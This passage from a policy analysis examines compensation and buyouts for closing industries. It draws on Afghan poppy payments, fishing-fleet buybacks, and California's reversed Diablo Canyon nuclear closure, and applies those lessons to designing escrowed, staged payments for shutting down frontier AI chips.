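A government that pays no compensation may also close industries too readily, because the losses do not appear in its budget. Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, studies this problem by treating the military draft as a taking. An army that can conscript people for less pay than they would accept as volunteers has a reason to use soldiers where it might otherwise buy equipment.

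But *Transition Policy* points out that officials who ignore losses they do not personally bear may also ignore gains they do not personally receive. If a government had to pay for an AI shutdown but received no money for preventing a disaster, it might act too late. Compensation would then correct officials' neglect of losses but encourage delay, which in an emergency could be more dangerous than that neglect.

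The political objection is harder to answer. The investment example takes the 40% risk as fixed, but owners can lobby to reduce it. Suppose the plant already exists and lobbying would cut the risk of withdrawal to 20%. Without compensation, lobbying raises the owner's expected return from 78 to 104, so the owner would spend up to 26 on it. If the government has promised to repay the full cost of the plant, lobbying raises the expected return from 118 to 124, so the owner would spend only up to 6.

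Refusing to pay may not prevent the investment. If an investor can cut the risk to 20% by spending less than 4 on lobbying, the plant is worth building without compensation. The threat of an unpaid withdrawal discourages investors only if they believe the government will carry it out.

Companies can also make a withdrawal less likely by making it more disruptive. An AI company might rush to sign up hospitals and banks as customers, partly because a government would hesitate to cut them off, and it would have more reason to do this if it expected no compensation. Blume and colleagues found that when investment can influence the government's decision, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient.

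### Partial payment and cut-off dates

A government can pay only part of the loss to try to reduce resistance without encouraging investment. In the example, a payment of 50 gives an expected return of 98, so nobody builds a new plant, but existing owners recover half the cost of theirs.

The right amount of compensation depends on how likely investors think a withdrawal is. If they put the risk at 35% instead of 40%, the expected return with the same payment is 102 and the plant becomes worth building. No fixed percentage will discourage every project that should not go ahead, and the government cannot observe what investors believe.

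A cut-off date can stop the prospect of compensation from encouraging new investment. The government pays for what owners built before a public warning, but not for anything they build afterwards. The owner of an existing plant might receive 100, while anyone considering a new one faces an expected return of 78 and does not build.

There is also an economic reason to treat old plants more leniently. Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, argues that past compliance with the law can reduce the benefit of changing it, and much the same is true of past investment. Closing a finished plant sacrifices 130 in future earnings, because the construction money is already spent. Preventing a new plant sacrifices only 30, because the investor keeps the 100 it would have cost to build. If each plant causes 80 in harm, the government should stop new plants but let existing ones run. A more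 harmful technology might justify closing existing plants too.

The cutoff date for compensation has to be in the past when the government announces it. If officials said in January that they would pay for everything built by June, companies would rush to build. Britain's slavery commissioners and Germany's Constitutional Court both applied past dates. Dutch judges were stricter, denying compensation even for coal plants built before the ban. The government must also keep to the date, because if it later pays people who invested despite the warning, investors will ignore future warnings.

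A cut-off date works less well in an industry that grows quickly. Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every year. One year after the cut-off, half of all chips would be too new to qualify for compensation, and after two years three-quarters would be. The owners of those chips would have strong reason to oppose a shutdown. The government would avoid paying for a rush to buy chips, but it would lose much of the cooperation that compensation was meant to secure.

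### Paying Afghan farmers to give up poppies

Compensation appears to have backfired in 2002, when Britain tried to pay for the destruction of Afghan opium poppies. After President Karzai banned poppy growing in January, the British offered farmers $350 for each jerib (almost half an acre) destroyed. *Counternarcotics* (2018), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), calls the program Operation Drown. RealClearPublicAffairs' *The Afghanistan Papers, Part 6* (2020) says farmers responded by planting as many poppies as they could, then offered some to the British and sold the rest.

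Most farmers cannot have planted their 2002 poppies in response to the offer, because they planted before they knew about it. Tractors were plowing up fields in April, two weeks before most farmers would have harvested them (Indiana Daily Student's *Poppy eradication plan begins* (2002)). But in the northern province of Badakhshan, where planting comes later, farmers saw others receiving payments and grew more poppies. Some farmers elsewhere claimed compensation for poppies they had never planted.

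The offer was also small compared with the crop's value. The 2002 harvest was about 3,400 tonnes from roughly 74,000 hectares, or 9 kilograms a jerib. At the price of $350 to $450 a kilogram reported in IWPR's *Opium Growers Defy Ban*, a jerib of opium sold for about $3,200 to $4,100. The offer was about a tenth of that, so hardly anyone would have planted poppies just to collect it. The payment was more like insurance, since a farmer could sell the crop if it survived and receive something if tractors destroyed it.

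Apparently only one in ten of the farmers who lost crops received any compensation. Official figures put the destroyed area at about 17,500 hectares. Paying $350 a jerib for all of it would have cost $30.6 million, close to the plan's reported budget of $30 million, but regional strongmen kept much of the money. In parts of Nangarhar province, payments fell to $90 or even $40 a jerib. SIGAR also mentions allegations that officials exaggerated how much they had destroyed.

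In November 2002 a British minister told Parliament that the scheme had destroyed an estimated 20% to 30% of the crop (Hansard (2002)). But the area under poppies grew by 8% in 2003 and by another 64% in 2004. High opium prices could explain much of that growth, so it doesn't prove that farmers were planting for compensation. The offer seems to have raised expectations, or at least failed to limit them. According to IWPR, a drug control official in Nangarhar said during the next season that farmers wanted $9,000 a jerib. That was more than twice what the opium was worth.

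The episode is therefore weaker evidence of moral hazard than the usual account suggests. It more strongly supports the conclusions that a government should not pay for destroyed assets unless it can check who owned them, and that breaking a promise of compensation makes later promises harder to believe.

### The dispute over an AI backstop

AI companies may already expect the government to protect them from losses. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" to help the company finance its data centers, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. Such a backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot.

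Such a promise makes risky projects cheaper to finance. If a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and leaving the lender with nothing, the lender must charge about 11% interest to break even. With a full government guarantee, the lender no longer needs to charge for that risk, and a data center that was too expensive to finance may become affordable. Taxpayers bear the risk instead, as in the plant example.

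OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, adding that taxpayers should not rescue companies that lose in the market (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). A day later, Trump administration officials ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

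Despite these denials, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Altman in January 2026 for assurances that OpenAI would not seek an open-ended bailout. Her letter, Warren (2026), cites reports that the company had committed to spending more than a trillion dollars but had not yet made a profit. She was concerned that executives and shareholders would keep any profits from this spending while taxpayers covered any losses (Senator Warren's office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026)).

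The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the bailout has already begun. It cites direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures help a growing industry grow faster. They show that the government favors AI companies, which is some reason to expect a rescue but doesn't prove that one would come.

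If companies already expect a rescue, a formal buyout offer might encourage little extra investment and could even discourage some. Suppose investors in the example expect to recover 50 after a withdrawal, which gives them an expected return of 98. If a new law capped the payment at 30 and they believed the cap would hold, their expected return would fall to 90. Clearly promising modest compensation can therefore be better for taxpayers than leaving investors to hope for more.

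However, expecting a bailout is different from expecting payment for a shutdown, because a shutdown would mean the government had decided that the company's services were too dangerous. Investors could reasonably expect help in a financial crisis and none after an AI disaster. Altman's statement is also inconclusive, because a company that the government closes has not lost in the market. AI companies probably expect some help, but not so much that a government can assume promising a buyout would have no effect on investment.

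### Whether a promised buyout would speed up chip purchases

No government appears to have offered AI companies a buyout, so any estimate of how an offer would affect chip purchases has to rely on theory. Announcing a buyout would encourage investors to buy chips because they might be compensated, but it would also discourage them by showing that the government was seriously considering a shutdown.

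Suppose a batch of chips costs 100 and earns 130, and investors initially see a 2% chance of a shutdown. Their expected return is 127.4. A government announcement then raises the perceived risk to 20%. Without compensation, the expected return falls to 104. It falls only to 124 if the government promises to repay the cost of the chips, and rises to 130 if the government also promises to cover lost profits.

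On these numbers, a promise to repay costs would cancel most of the slowdown in purchases that a warning would otherwise cause, whereas a promise to cover forgone profits would speed purchases up. This is a good reason to base any payment on what companies spent rather than what they hoped to earn. Spending is also much easier to check than profits, because companies have invoices for it.

Even repaying only costs becomes a problem as a shutdown becomes more likely. If investors expect a 60% chance of a shutdown, their expected return is 52 without compensation and 112 with it. With compensation, companies would keep buying chips almost until the day of the shutdown, when the government would most want them to stop. Limited supplies of chips and electricity would slow them down, but they could still place orders and sign contracts that increased the compensation owed.

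A government could set a cut-off date and pay a lower rate of compensation for chips bought after it. For example, it could repay the full cost of chips that companies already owned on that date and 40% of the cost of later ones. Investors would then stop buying chips once they put the risk of a shutdown above 33%, compared with 23% if owners got no compensation for later chips. If investors put the risk between 23% and 33%, taxpayers would help pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought, in return for weaker opposition from the newest owners.

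## Paid capacity that comes back: fishing fleet buybacks

The fourth premise is that the exit lasts. A government can pay owners to give up their equipment and find a few years later that other owners, places or equipment have replaced the capacity it bought. This is called leakage. Fishing has a long record of it, because governments have been paying owners for decades to scrap boats or give up permits, in buyouts known as buybacks.

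### Why governments pay for boats

Nobody owns a fish until someone catches it, so fishermen gain by buying bigger boats and getting to the fish first. As a result, fleets grow larger than they need to be. GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this competition the "race to fish". A smaller fleet should cost less to run and put less pressure on the fish, and buying out fishermen who volunteer is easier than canceling permits.

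Many buybacks are also a form of relief, and a payment made for that purpose succeeds even if the fisherman spends it on another boat. US officials told GAO that they had not assessed how much Washington State's salmon buybacks reduced fishing, because they regarded the payments as disaster aid.

A buyback helps the fish only if the total catch falls. Where a government enforces a catch limit, the limit protects the fish, and the remaining boats divide the sellers' share. If the limit is weak or missing, the remaining boats can fish more.

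### The least active boats sell first

An owner who hardly fishes loses little by selling, so the cheapest offers in a buyback may remove very little fishing. *Fisheries Buybacks*, a 2007 book edited by Curtis and Squires, discusses this as adverse selection. Germany's coal auctions have the same problem.

Suppose 100 boats catch 1,000 tonnes of fish a year. The government buys out 20 of them, which together catch only 50 tonnes. It has removed 20% of the boats but only 5% of the catch. If the other 80 boats then increase their effort by 6%, and their catch rises in proportion, the total is:

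950 × 1.06 = 1,007 tonnes

The catch is now slightly higher than before the buyback. For a boat that spends 150 days a year at sea, a 6% increase is only nine more days. If the 20 boats bought out had been average, they would have caught 200 tonnes, and the remaining boats would have had to catch 25% more to make up for them.

Auditors have found governments paying for boats that were not fishing. *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011), a European Court of Auditors report, examined ten scrapping payments each in France, Spain and England. Five of the 30 boats were inactive. One Spanish owner received €1.6 million for a boat that had had a severe fire nine months before he applied. In England, officials advised the owner of an unlicensed boat to license it again. He did so for nine days, then gave up the license and collected £14,000. Cod made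 up only 0.1% to 1.4% of the landings of four French boats scrapped to protect cod. The sample is too small to show how common such payments were, but it shows that the eligibility rules were easy to satisfy.

### The remaining boats catch more

In 2021 the Netherlands bought out shrimp licenses on the Wadden Sea, which cut the number of active boats by about 20%. The remaining boats fished more, and total fishing effort there did not change significantly. Their owners still made a profit the following year, helped by good shrimp prices.

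Owners can also catch more without spending longer at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* warns of "capital stuffing", in which owners who cannot add boats make their existing ones larger or more powerful. Better fish-finding equipment has much the same effect.

The European Court of Auditors estimated how far better technology had offset the shrinking of European fleets. Between 1992 and 2008, the tonnage and engine power of the fleets of 12 EU countries fell by 29%. The European Commission thought that technology was making boats about 3% better at catching fish each year, which compounds to 60% over 16 years. The fleet's catching ability relative to 1992 was therefore:

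(1 − 0.29) × 1.60 = 1.14

On this estimate, the smaller fleet could catch 14% more than the larger one had. The calculation is rough, since it applies one rate of improvement to every kind of boat. It doesn't isolate the effect of buybacks, because high fuel prices, mergers and business closures also helped shrink the fleet.

Subsidies paid for some of the improvement. EU funds could pay for safer or more efficient equipment as long as it did not help a boat catch more fish, but gains in safety or efficiency are hard to separate from gains in the ability to catch fish. A British skipper told the auditors that his new propulsion system, installed with EU support, had made his boat faster and increased his catch.

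### Sellers buy new boats and idle permits come back into use

The New England buyback of 1995 to 1998 had little adverse selection. The US government paid $24.4 million for 79 boats that held less than 5% of the permits but caught 19% of the region's groundfish, such as cod and haddock. Much of the fishing capacity that came back did so through the permits the government had not bought.

Almost 800 of the permits that remained in 1999 belonged to boats that had caught little or no groundfish that year, and the program did nothing to stop their owners from fishing more. Sixty-two previously inactive boats began catching groundfish after 1996. Judged by size and engine power, they had over two-thirds of the fishing potential of the 79 boats the government had bought. But in 1998 they caught only 1.5 million pounds, a tenth of what the 79 had caught in 1996.

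Some sellers returned as well. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers in early 2000 and found that 26 were still active in the groundfish fishery. Twelve had spent buyback money on another boat, and nine of those boats mainly fished for groundfish. Nine sellers now fished mainly for lobster, which was already being overfished, and only six had retired. The boats that returning sellers bought landed 0.7 million pounds more in 1998 than they had under their previous owners.

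By 1998, these two groups together had undone about 15% of the reduction. That is much less than the two-thirds figure, and it better measures the effect on fish up to then. The two-thirds figure measures how much fishing could return if stocks or prices improved. Neither figure includes any extra fishing by boats that had been active all along.

Leakage can also cross borders. Washington State bought salmon permits but let the sellers keep their boats, and in 1998 at least 229 of them caught fish in Oregon or Alaska. Those in Oregon had increased their salmon catch by more than 70% since 1994. According to *Buybacks in Fisheries*, when Italy bought out boats on its own, other countries expanded their fleets.

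Denmark paid owners to scrap 34 boats in 2009 and 2010, under a program for coping with high fuel prices, and required them to spend at least as much as they received on modernizing or replacing boats. The money helped pay for six new boats and four imported ones, even though EU rules prohibited direct aid for building boats. The tonnage of the boats in the program rose from 5,742 to 6,639. Danish officials nevertheless reported a 43% reduction, because their starting figure included 5,813 tons of unused rights to add boats.

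### Owners wait for the next offer

An owner may keep an unprofitable boat in the fleet if they think the government might buy it. Suppose an idle boat costs €10,000 a year to keep, and the owner sees a 15% chance each year that the government will offer €100,000 for it. That chance is worth €15,000 a year on average, which is more than the cost of keeping the boat, so the owner keeps a boat they would otherwise have scrapped.

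Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) used an economic model in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* and concluded that buybacks generally harm both conservation and the fishery's economic performance when fishermen anticipate them. The prospect of a buyback encourages investment in boats, just as promised compensation can encourage investment in plants. Their result does not apply to unexpected buybacks.

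British Columbia has bought back salmon boats or licenses five times in three decades, according to Grafton and Nelson in *The Effects of Buy-Back Programs in the British Columbia Salmon Fishery*. Fishermen there had good reason to expect another offer, though this does not prove that they kept boats because they expected one. *Fisheries Buybacks* reports anecdotal evidence that boat owners in Norway dropped a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves once the government seemed willing to pay.

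The broadest assessment, *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work* (Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates, 1999), compared the results of programs around the world with their objectives. It found that good design could help, but that buybacks were generally not an effective solution to the problems that had prompted them. A survey like this cannot show what would have happened without the payments, and governments tend to buy boats in fisheries that are already in trouble, which may make buybacks look worse than they are. But this does not explain the leakage in New England, where GAO could identify the boats that came back.

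### Two buybacks that lasted

In 1998 Congress arranged to buy nine of the 30 factory trawlers (ships that process fish on board) that were catching pollock in the Bering Sea. The nine ships cost $90.2 million, including a $75 million loan that the remaining fishermen had to repay. Eight were scrapped, and the ninth can never fish in US waters again. The law also prohibited additional factory trawlers, except as replacements, and limited the use of the remaining 21 in other fisheries.

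It also encouraged the owners of those 21 ships to form a cooperative, which gave each member a fixed share of the catch. Members could no longer gain by racing each other, so extra boats only added to their costs. In 1999 the cooperative left four more trawlers idle and still caught its full allocation. GAO reported this only two years after the law passed, so the result is early, but it was the opposite of New England's.

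On the Pacific coast, a 2003 buyback retired 91 groundfish trawlers for $46 million. To counter adverse selection, its auction divided each owner's bid by the value of the fish the boat had been landing. A $100,000 bid for a boat that landed $50,000 of fish a year would score 2, while a $300,000 bid for one that landed $300,000 would score 1 and be the better buy.

The government announced at the same time that catches after 2003 would not count toward any future quotas, so the remaining boats had less reason to fish harder. When it introduced tradable quotas in 2011, it gave the remaining permit owners the sellers' share for free, including about 40% of the quota for some valuable species. A loan had covered $36 million of the buyback's cost. The groundfish fleet was repaying about $28 million of that through a 5% fee on its landings, and fees on crab and shrimp covered the rest. The industry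 had approved the buyback and the debt with over 85% of the vote.

*Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, 2017) examined whether the buyback was a good deal for the owners of the boats that stayed. At market prices, the extra quota was worth an average of $4.1 million a year between 2011 and 2014, compared with $3.3 million in fees. After a full share of the boats' fixed costs was subtracted, however, the extra profit was only $2.4 million. The fees were higher than necessary to repay the loan on time, and the buyback probably paid off overall, though not for every owner. Capacity did not return, and outside the whiting fishery the number of active boats fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014.

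The quotas may explain much of that, and Holland, Steiner and Warlick did not estimate what would have happened without them. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) came closer to isolating the buyback's effect by comparing ports that lost different shares of their capacity. They found that active boats benefited in the ports with larger reductions. This is good evidence that a buyback can help the fishermen who stay, but they can also gain by catching fish that the departed boats would have caught.

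Tradable quotas can shrink a fleet with little public money. The European Court of Auditors reports that Denmark's fishing capacity fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without scrapping aid, as the country introduced tradable quotas for most of its fleet. Owners who wanted to leave could sell their quota to those who stayed. But Clark, Munro and colleagues (2007) warn in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that such quotas may not fully remove the problem of anticipated buybacks, because owners may invest too much before the quotas begin.

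If enforceable rights are the main thing that keeps fishing capacity from returning, the payment may matter mainly because it makes those rights easier to introduce. Officials told GAO that the Bering Sea buyback had made it easier to move to a cooperative by reducing the number of vessels in the fishery.

### Scrapping boats after Brexit

In 2011 the European Commission proposed to stop paying for fishing boats to be scrapped, according to MercoPress (2011). After Brexit, EU money paid for it again. The trade agreement with the United Kingdom had reduced Ireland's fishing quotas, and the Irish government offered to buy boats so that those who kept fishing could make a living from the smaller quotas. It hoped to remove 8,000 gross tons, a minister told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2023). By November 2023, 39 boats totaling 6,300 tons were leaving the fleet, about 80% of the target,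 according to a later answer in the Oireachtas (2023). *Brexit Voluntary Permanent Cessation Scheme* (2025), from the Irish fisheries agency BIM, lists payments totaling €59.3 million, or about €1.5 million a boat.

The quota cuts had already reduced how much Irish boats could legally catch, so scrapping some boats gave the others a larger share but did not by itself leave more fish in the sea. The profits of the remaining boats are therefore a better measure of the Irish scheme than the state of the stocks.

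EU rules for such aid barred compensated crew members from returning to fishing for five years, but even in this scheme, the task force that proposed the buyback wanted to leave out the ban if possible (Government of Ireland's *McConalogue welcomes State aid approval for Brexit Voluntary Decommissioning Scheme for whitefish*). In the Netherlands, Fishing News' *Generous Dutch scheme leading to rumoured reinvestment* reported rumors that sellers were reinvesting in fishing, but rumors in the trade press are weak evidence.

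### Closing the way back

The buybacks that reduced capacity for good came with limits on new boats and removed the reward for fishing harder. In New England, by contrast, owners of idle permits could start fishing and sellers could buy their way back in. A buyback keeps capacity down only if the government blocks both new entry and added fishing effort, and keeps doing so after it has paid.

A limit on fleet capacity also has to be low enough to restrain growth. At the end of 2009, the EU fleet could have grown by almost 200,000 tons without exceeding its legal ceiling. Some industry representatives now want the EU to raise or redefine its ceilings, arguing that cleaner engines need more space. Seas At Risk (2026), an environmental group, objects that they have offered no hard numbers to support this.

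For AI, keeping bought-out capacity from returning would mean preventing a company that had accepted a buyout from reselling its chips and competitors from hiring its staff to continue the same work. The government would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power as training became more efficient, or the remaining chips could make up for the ones it had paid to remove.

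## Closure deals that were reversed: Diablo Canyon and others

In the fishing buybacks, capacity came back through boats and permits the government had not bought. A closure can also fail because a later government wants the old technology back. The commitment problem therefore affects both sides of a buyout, because owners have to trust the government to pay them and the public has to trust future governments to keep the closure in force.

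### Why deals that benefit everyone still fail

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and hold each other to their promises will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain, then share it through payments. If politics worked that way, every closure whose gains exceeded its losses (the Kaldor-Hicks test) would happen. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains that it doesn't, because no outside authority can enforce a government's promises. People who keep power can break their word later, and if they hand power over in return for payment, its new holders can refuse to pay. A company that closes gives up power in much the same way, because it loses the customers, staff and money that helped it resist.

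In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) describe a second obstacle: people may not know in advance whether they will lose. In an example like theirs, a reform gives 51 of 100 voters $5 each and costs the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. Suppose 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each expects to lose about 76 cents. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails.

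The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but a cautious voter would not rely on the promise, because after the reform the 51 winners would have enough votes to reject the compensation. Uncertainty can also undo a reform that has passed, if people who expected to gain find out they have lost.

An owner with a contract or a constitutional right can sue for payment, as Germany's nuclear companies did, although Britain's 1965 Act canceled Burmah Oil's claim before any court had set an amount. But a court will rarely order a legislature to keep a plant closed, because one legislature normally cannot bind the next. Even a small risk of reversal grows over successive governments. If each new government has a 10% chance of reopening an industry, the chance that the closure survives five governments is 0.9^5, or 59%.

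### The 2016 agreement at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, on the coast of San Luis Obispo County, is California's last nuclear plant. It has about 1,500 employees and generates around 9% of the state's electricity. The federal licenses for its two reactors were due to expire in 2024 and 2025, and in 2009 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), applied to extend them by 20 years. In June 2016 PG&E agreed instead to close the reactors when the licenses expired.

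PG&E made the agreement to retire Diablo Canyon with two labor organizations, three environmental groups and a local nuclear safety group. *Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company for Approval of the Retirement* (2016) sets out the terms. Staff would receive $352.1 million for staying until the plant closed and $11.3 million for retraining, and the county would receive $49.5 million to offset lost property tax. Electricity customers would fund these payments. The environmental groups agreed not to demand an environmental review of the plant's coastal lease, and most of the signatories would support PG&E's request to recover its spending on license renewal.

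PG&E was giving up less than it seems. It expected to sell less electricity as customers switched to other suppliers and installed solar panels, and new rules on cooling water could have made Diablo Canyon more expensive to run. Like the Spanish mining companies, it agreed to close an operation whose prospects already looked poor.

Under the agreement, PG&E suspended its application for new licenses at once but would withdraw it permanently only after state regulators had given final approval. Friends of the Earth, one of the environmental groups, would drop its federal court case at the same point, so neither had to make its main concession before the other did.

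Staff and local governments were more exposed. A later accord had raised the local payments to $85 million, according to a press release carried by Power Magazine. In January 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission approved the closure but removed the local payments and cut the staff retention money to about $211 million, ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018) reports. The commission said it could not legally charge electricity customers for things like schools. It also thought the local payments had "more to do with PG&E's litigation needs" than with the local economy, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's legislative analysis, *SB 931* (2026).

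The closure had been approved, but the people it would hurt had lost much of their compensation. The plant's main union, IBEW 1245 (2018), describes many months of lobbying to restore a promised 25% retention bonus. In September 2018 the governor signed a law requiring the commission to fund both programs in full. The staff may have succeeded partly because PG&E needed them for another seven years. Workers at an already closed plant would have had less bargaining power.

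### The 2022 reversal

By 2022 state energy agencies were warning of electricity shortages during extreme heat. Two weeks before the legislative session ended, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration asked lawmakers to keep Diablo Canyon open, according to CalMatters (2025). Newsom signed the resulting law on 2 September. It invalidated the commission's closure decision and let one reactor run until October 2029 and the other until October 2030. It also provided for a state loan to PG&E, starting at $600 million and rising to as much as $1.4 billion.

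The environmental groups could not recover everything they had given up. The state granted the coastal lease in June 2016, a week after the agreement became public, and the groups had waived their right to demand a review. In return they received a closing date that an ordinary majority of lawmakers could change.

The reversal may still have been sensible. If the warnings were right, closing the plant on time could have caused blackouts, and burning more gas would have raised emissions. If a government could not break such a promise, it also could not change course when circumstances changed.

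### Who kept the money

No one paid to accept the closure appears to have returned any money. The 2022 law protected the $85 million in local payments and extended the staff's retention benefits for the rest of the plant's life, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times (2022).

| Recipient | What the payment was for | What happened after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | $352.1 million to stay until closure | Benefits continued |
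| Schools, county and cities | $85 million to adjust to closure | They kept it, and payments ended in 2025 |
| PG&E | Loan of up to $1.4 billion to stay open | Federal money should repay part of it |

In its analysis of a 2026 bill, the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy noted that in 2023 and 2024 local governments and schools received both property tax from Diablo Canyon and the money meant to replace it. The bill would have given them another $41.7 million over five years. Supporters argued that communities living with the plant still needed help paying for services such as schools and fire protection. The committee recommended two annual payments instead of five, funded by a fee customers already paid to support the plant. In August PG&E volunteered $16 million, which made the bill unnecessary, according to Zinn (2026), in *PG&E's Voluntary $16 Million Payment To SLO County Nullifies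 Need For Current Legislation*.

The state might not recover all of its loan. Officials had told lawmakers that a federal award would cover it, but the award cannot exceed $1.1 billion and only $741.4 million of that is guaranteed. CalMatters found that the state might have to forgive up to $588 million. The loan can otherwise be repaid only from other federal funds and any profit from the plant's final year. PG&E does not have to use its own money to repay the loan, as long as it has spent the loan on the plant. The first federal payment, of $271 million, came in August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Diablo Canyon receives partial Civil Nuclear Credit payment* (2026).

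California therefore made electricity customers pay for a closure and then lent the plant's owner public money to cancel it. A better contract would have tied the local payments to the tax revenue actually lost, so that they stopped if the plant stayed open, and would have given the recipients a reason to defend the closure. Instead, the recipients could keep the closure money and also gain from an extension.

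### The position in late 2026

In April 2026 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed Diablo Canyon's licenses until 2044 and 2045. PG&E had promised in 2016 to abandon license renewal, but it filed a new application in 2023, once the state wanted the plant to keep running. State law still requires the reactors to close by 2029 and 2030, and only the legislature can change that.

Labor and business groups launched a campaign in April for a longer extension for Diablo Canyon. In August a coalition of local officials asked the state to act quickly (Baustin, 2026, *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations*). Newsom replied that the next administration would decide (Baustin, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says he won't extend operations for California's sole nuclear power plant*).

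The American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), a letter urging lawmakers to extend the plant's life, warned that PG&E needs about two years to buy fuel and so needed a decision in 2026. The legislature was due to adjourn on 31 August. Penn's *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026) reported that the state was still only considering an extension in September. A new governor and legislature will face the question in 2027.

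### Reversals in Turkey, Belgium and the United States

In June 1971 Turkey announced that it would ban opium poppies from the following year's harvest. The United States, which blamed Turkish opium for much of its heroin, promised about $35 million to compensate for the losses. The government that accepted this deal depended on the army's support. After elections in 1973, a new government led by Bülent Ecevit had to answer to the farmers, and it lifted the ban in July 1974.

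The reversal did less damage than Washington had feared. Turkey licensed its growers and required them to deliver uncut poppy heads, from which factories extracted the drug for medical use. Little opium then reached the illegal market, and these controls on harvesting lasted longer than the policy of paying farmers not to grow poppies.

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close each of its seven reactors after 40 years of operation. It postponed some of the closures, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 it decided to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035. Their owner, Engie, had been preparing to shut them down, so it could demand good terms for changing its plans. The state agreed to take a half share in the two reactors, and Engie paid €15 billion to hand over its future liability for nuclear waste. Parliament repealed the 2003 law in May 2025, but the other five reactors closed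 anyway.

The American restarts did not break any buyout, because the owners had closed the reactors for commercial reasons. But they show how much value a closed plant can gain. Three Mile Island's surviving reactor shut in 2019 because it was losing money. Five years later its owner agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers. In 2025 Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which had closed in 2020. If an owner had sold either plant to the government at its 2019 value, it would soon have wanted the plant back.

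### What makes a closure harder to undo

Three Mile Island's owner could plan a restart because the reactor was still largely intact. Once workers have cut up a reactor, reopening the plant means building a new one. Destroying an AI company's chips would have a similar effect, and inspectors can count the chips as they are shredded. But it would only prevent a restart until the company found other chips, because any hidden copies of its models would survive.

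A company can restart switched-off chips more easily than a closed reactor. Restarting a reactor takes years of repairs, inspections and public hearings, which give opponents time to object. An intact data center might be running again within days or weeks. As long as the chips existed, inspectors would therefore have to keep checking that they were off, for instance by monitoring electricity use.

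Surrendering an operating license delays a restart, because the owner must apply again, but does not rule one out. In 2022 the owner of the Palisades reactor in Michigan told federal regulators that the plant had closed permanently, which ended its permission to operate. The regulators restored that permission in 2025. AI companies in the United States generally have no such license to surrender. Congress could create one for large data centers, but a later Congress could restore a surrendered license just as quickly. A treaty would be somewhat stronger because foreign governments could object to a breach, though Turkey ended its opium poppy ban despite American objections.

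Suppose a business is worth 100 to its owner and the government offers to pay 120 after it closes. The owner should accept only if the chance of being paid is above 83%. If the government pays 60 of that in advance, the owner needs only a 67% chance of receiving the other 60. Paying everything in advance removes the owner's doubts about being paid but leaves the public with nothing to withhold if the business reopens.

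Staged payments deter a restart only while they are worth more than the profit from reopening. An owner who receives 12 a year to stay closed will do so if the business could earn 10, but will reopen if it could earn 20. Restarts would be hard to deter in frontier AI because a shutdown would make AI services scarce, and the first company to restart might have the market almost to itself. The government could require a company that restarts to repay everything it has received, with interest. It should also schedule the last payments well after the closure, unlike Germany's agreement with RWE, which pays the last installment before the largest units close.

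In escrow, an independent party holds the money and releases it when the owner has met agreed conditions. This addresses the border-state congressmen's complaint that a future Congress might not pay. For AI, the trustee could pay part of the money once inspectors have sealed or destroyed a company's chips, and the rest over several years of compliance. The conditions should depend on chips, which inspectors can count, rather than on a company's word that it has deleted a model.

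Escrow protects the owner better than it protects the public. A trustee can withhold money from a company that secretly restarts, but cannot stop a legislature from repealing the ban. Under the contract, a company that secretly restarts should therefore lose its remaining payments, while one that the government invites to reopen might keep what it has received and give up the rest. Without such a rule, a company might do what PG&E did and receive public money for staying open after others had been paid to accept its closure. The government would also have to fund the escrow before the emergency, or at least pass a law that let officials fund it within days.

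These methods work best together. If each payment follows the verified destruction of some of the chips, neither side ever gives up much more than it has received. With 10,000 chips and a price of 120, for example, the trustee could release 12 for every 1,000 chips destroyed. If either side broke off halfway, the owner would have half the money and the government would have removed half the chips. The remaining 5,000 could still be dangerous, though, because they would be more than enough to run a model.

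### When the withdrawal is meant to end

Many proposals would halt frontier AI only until researchers can make it safe. Destroying chips would then waste equipment that people hoped to use again. Such a pause instead requires somebody to preserve the assets and keep them ready, which is the opposite of the measures above.

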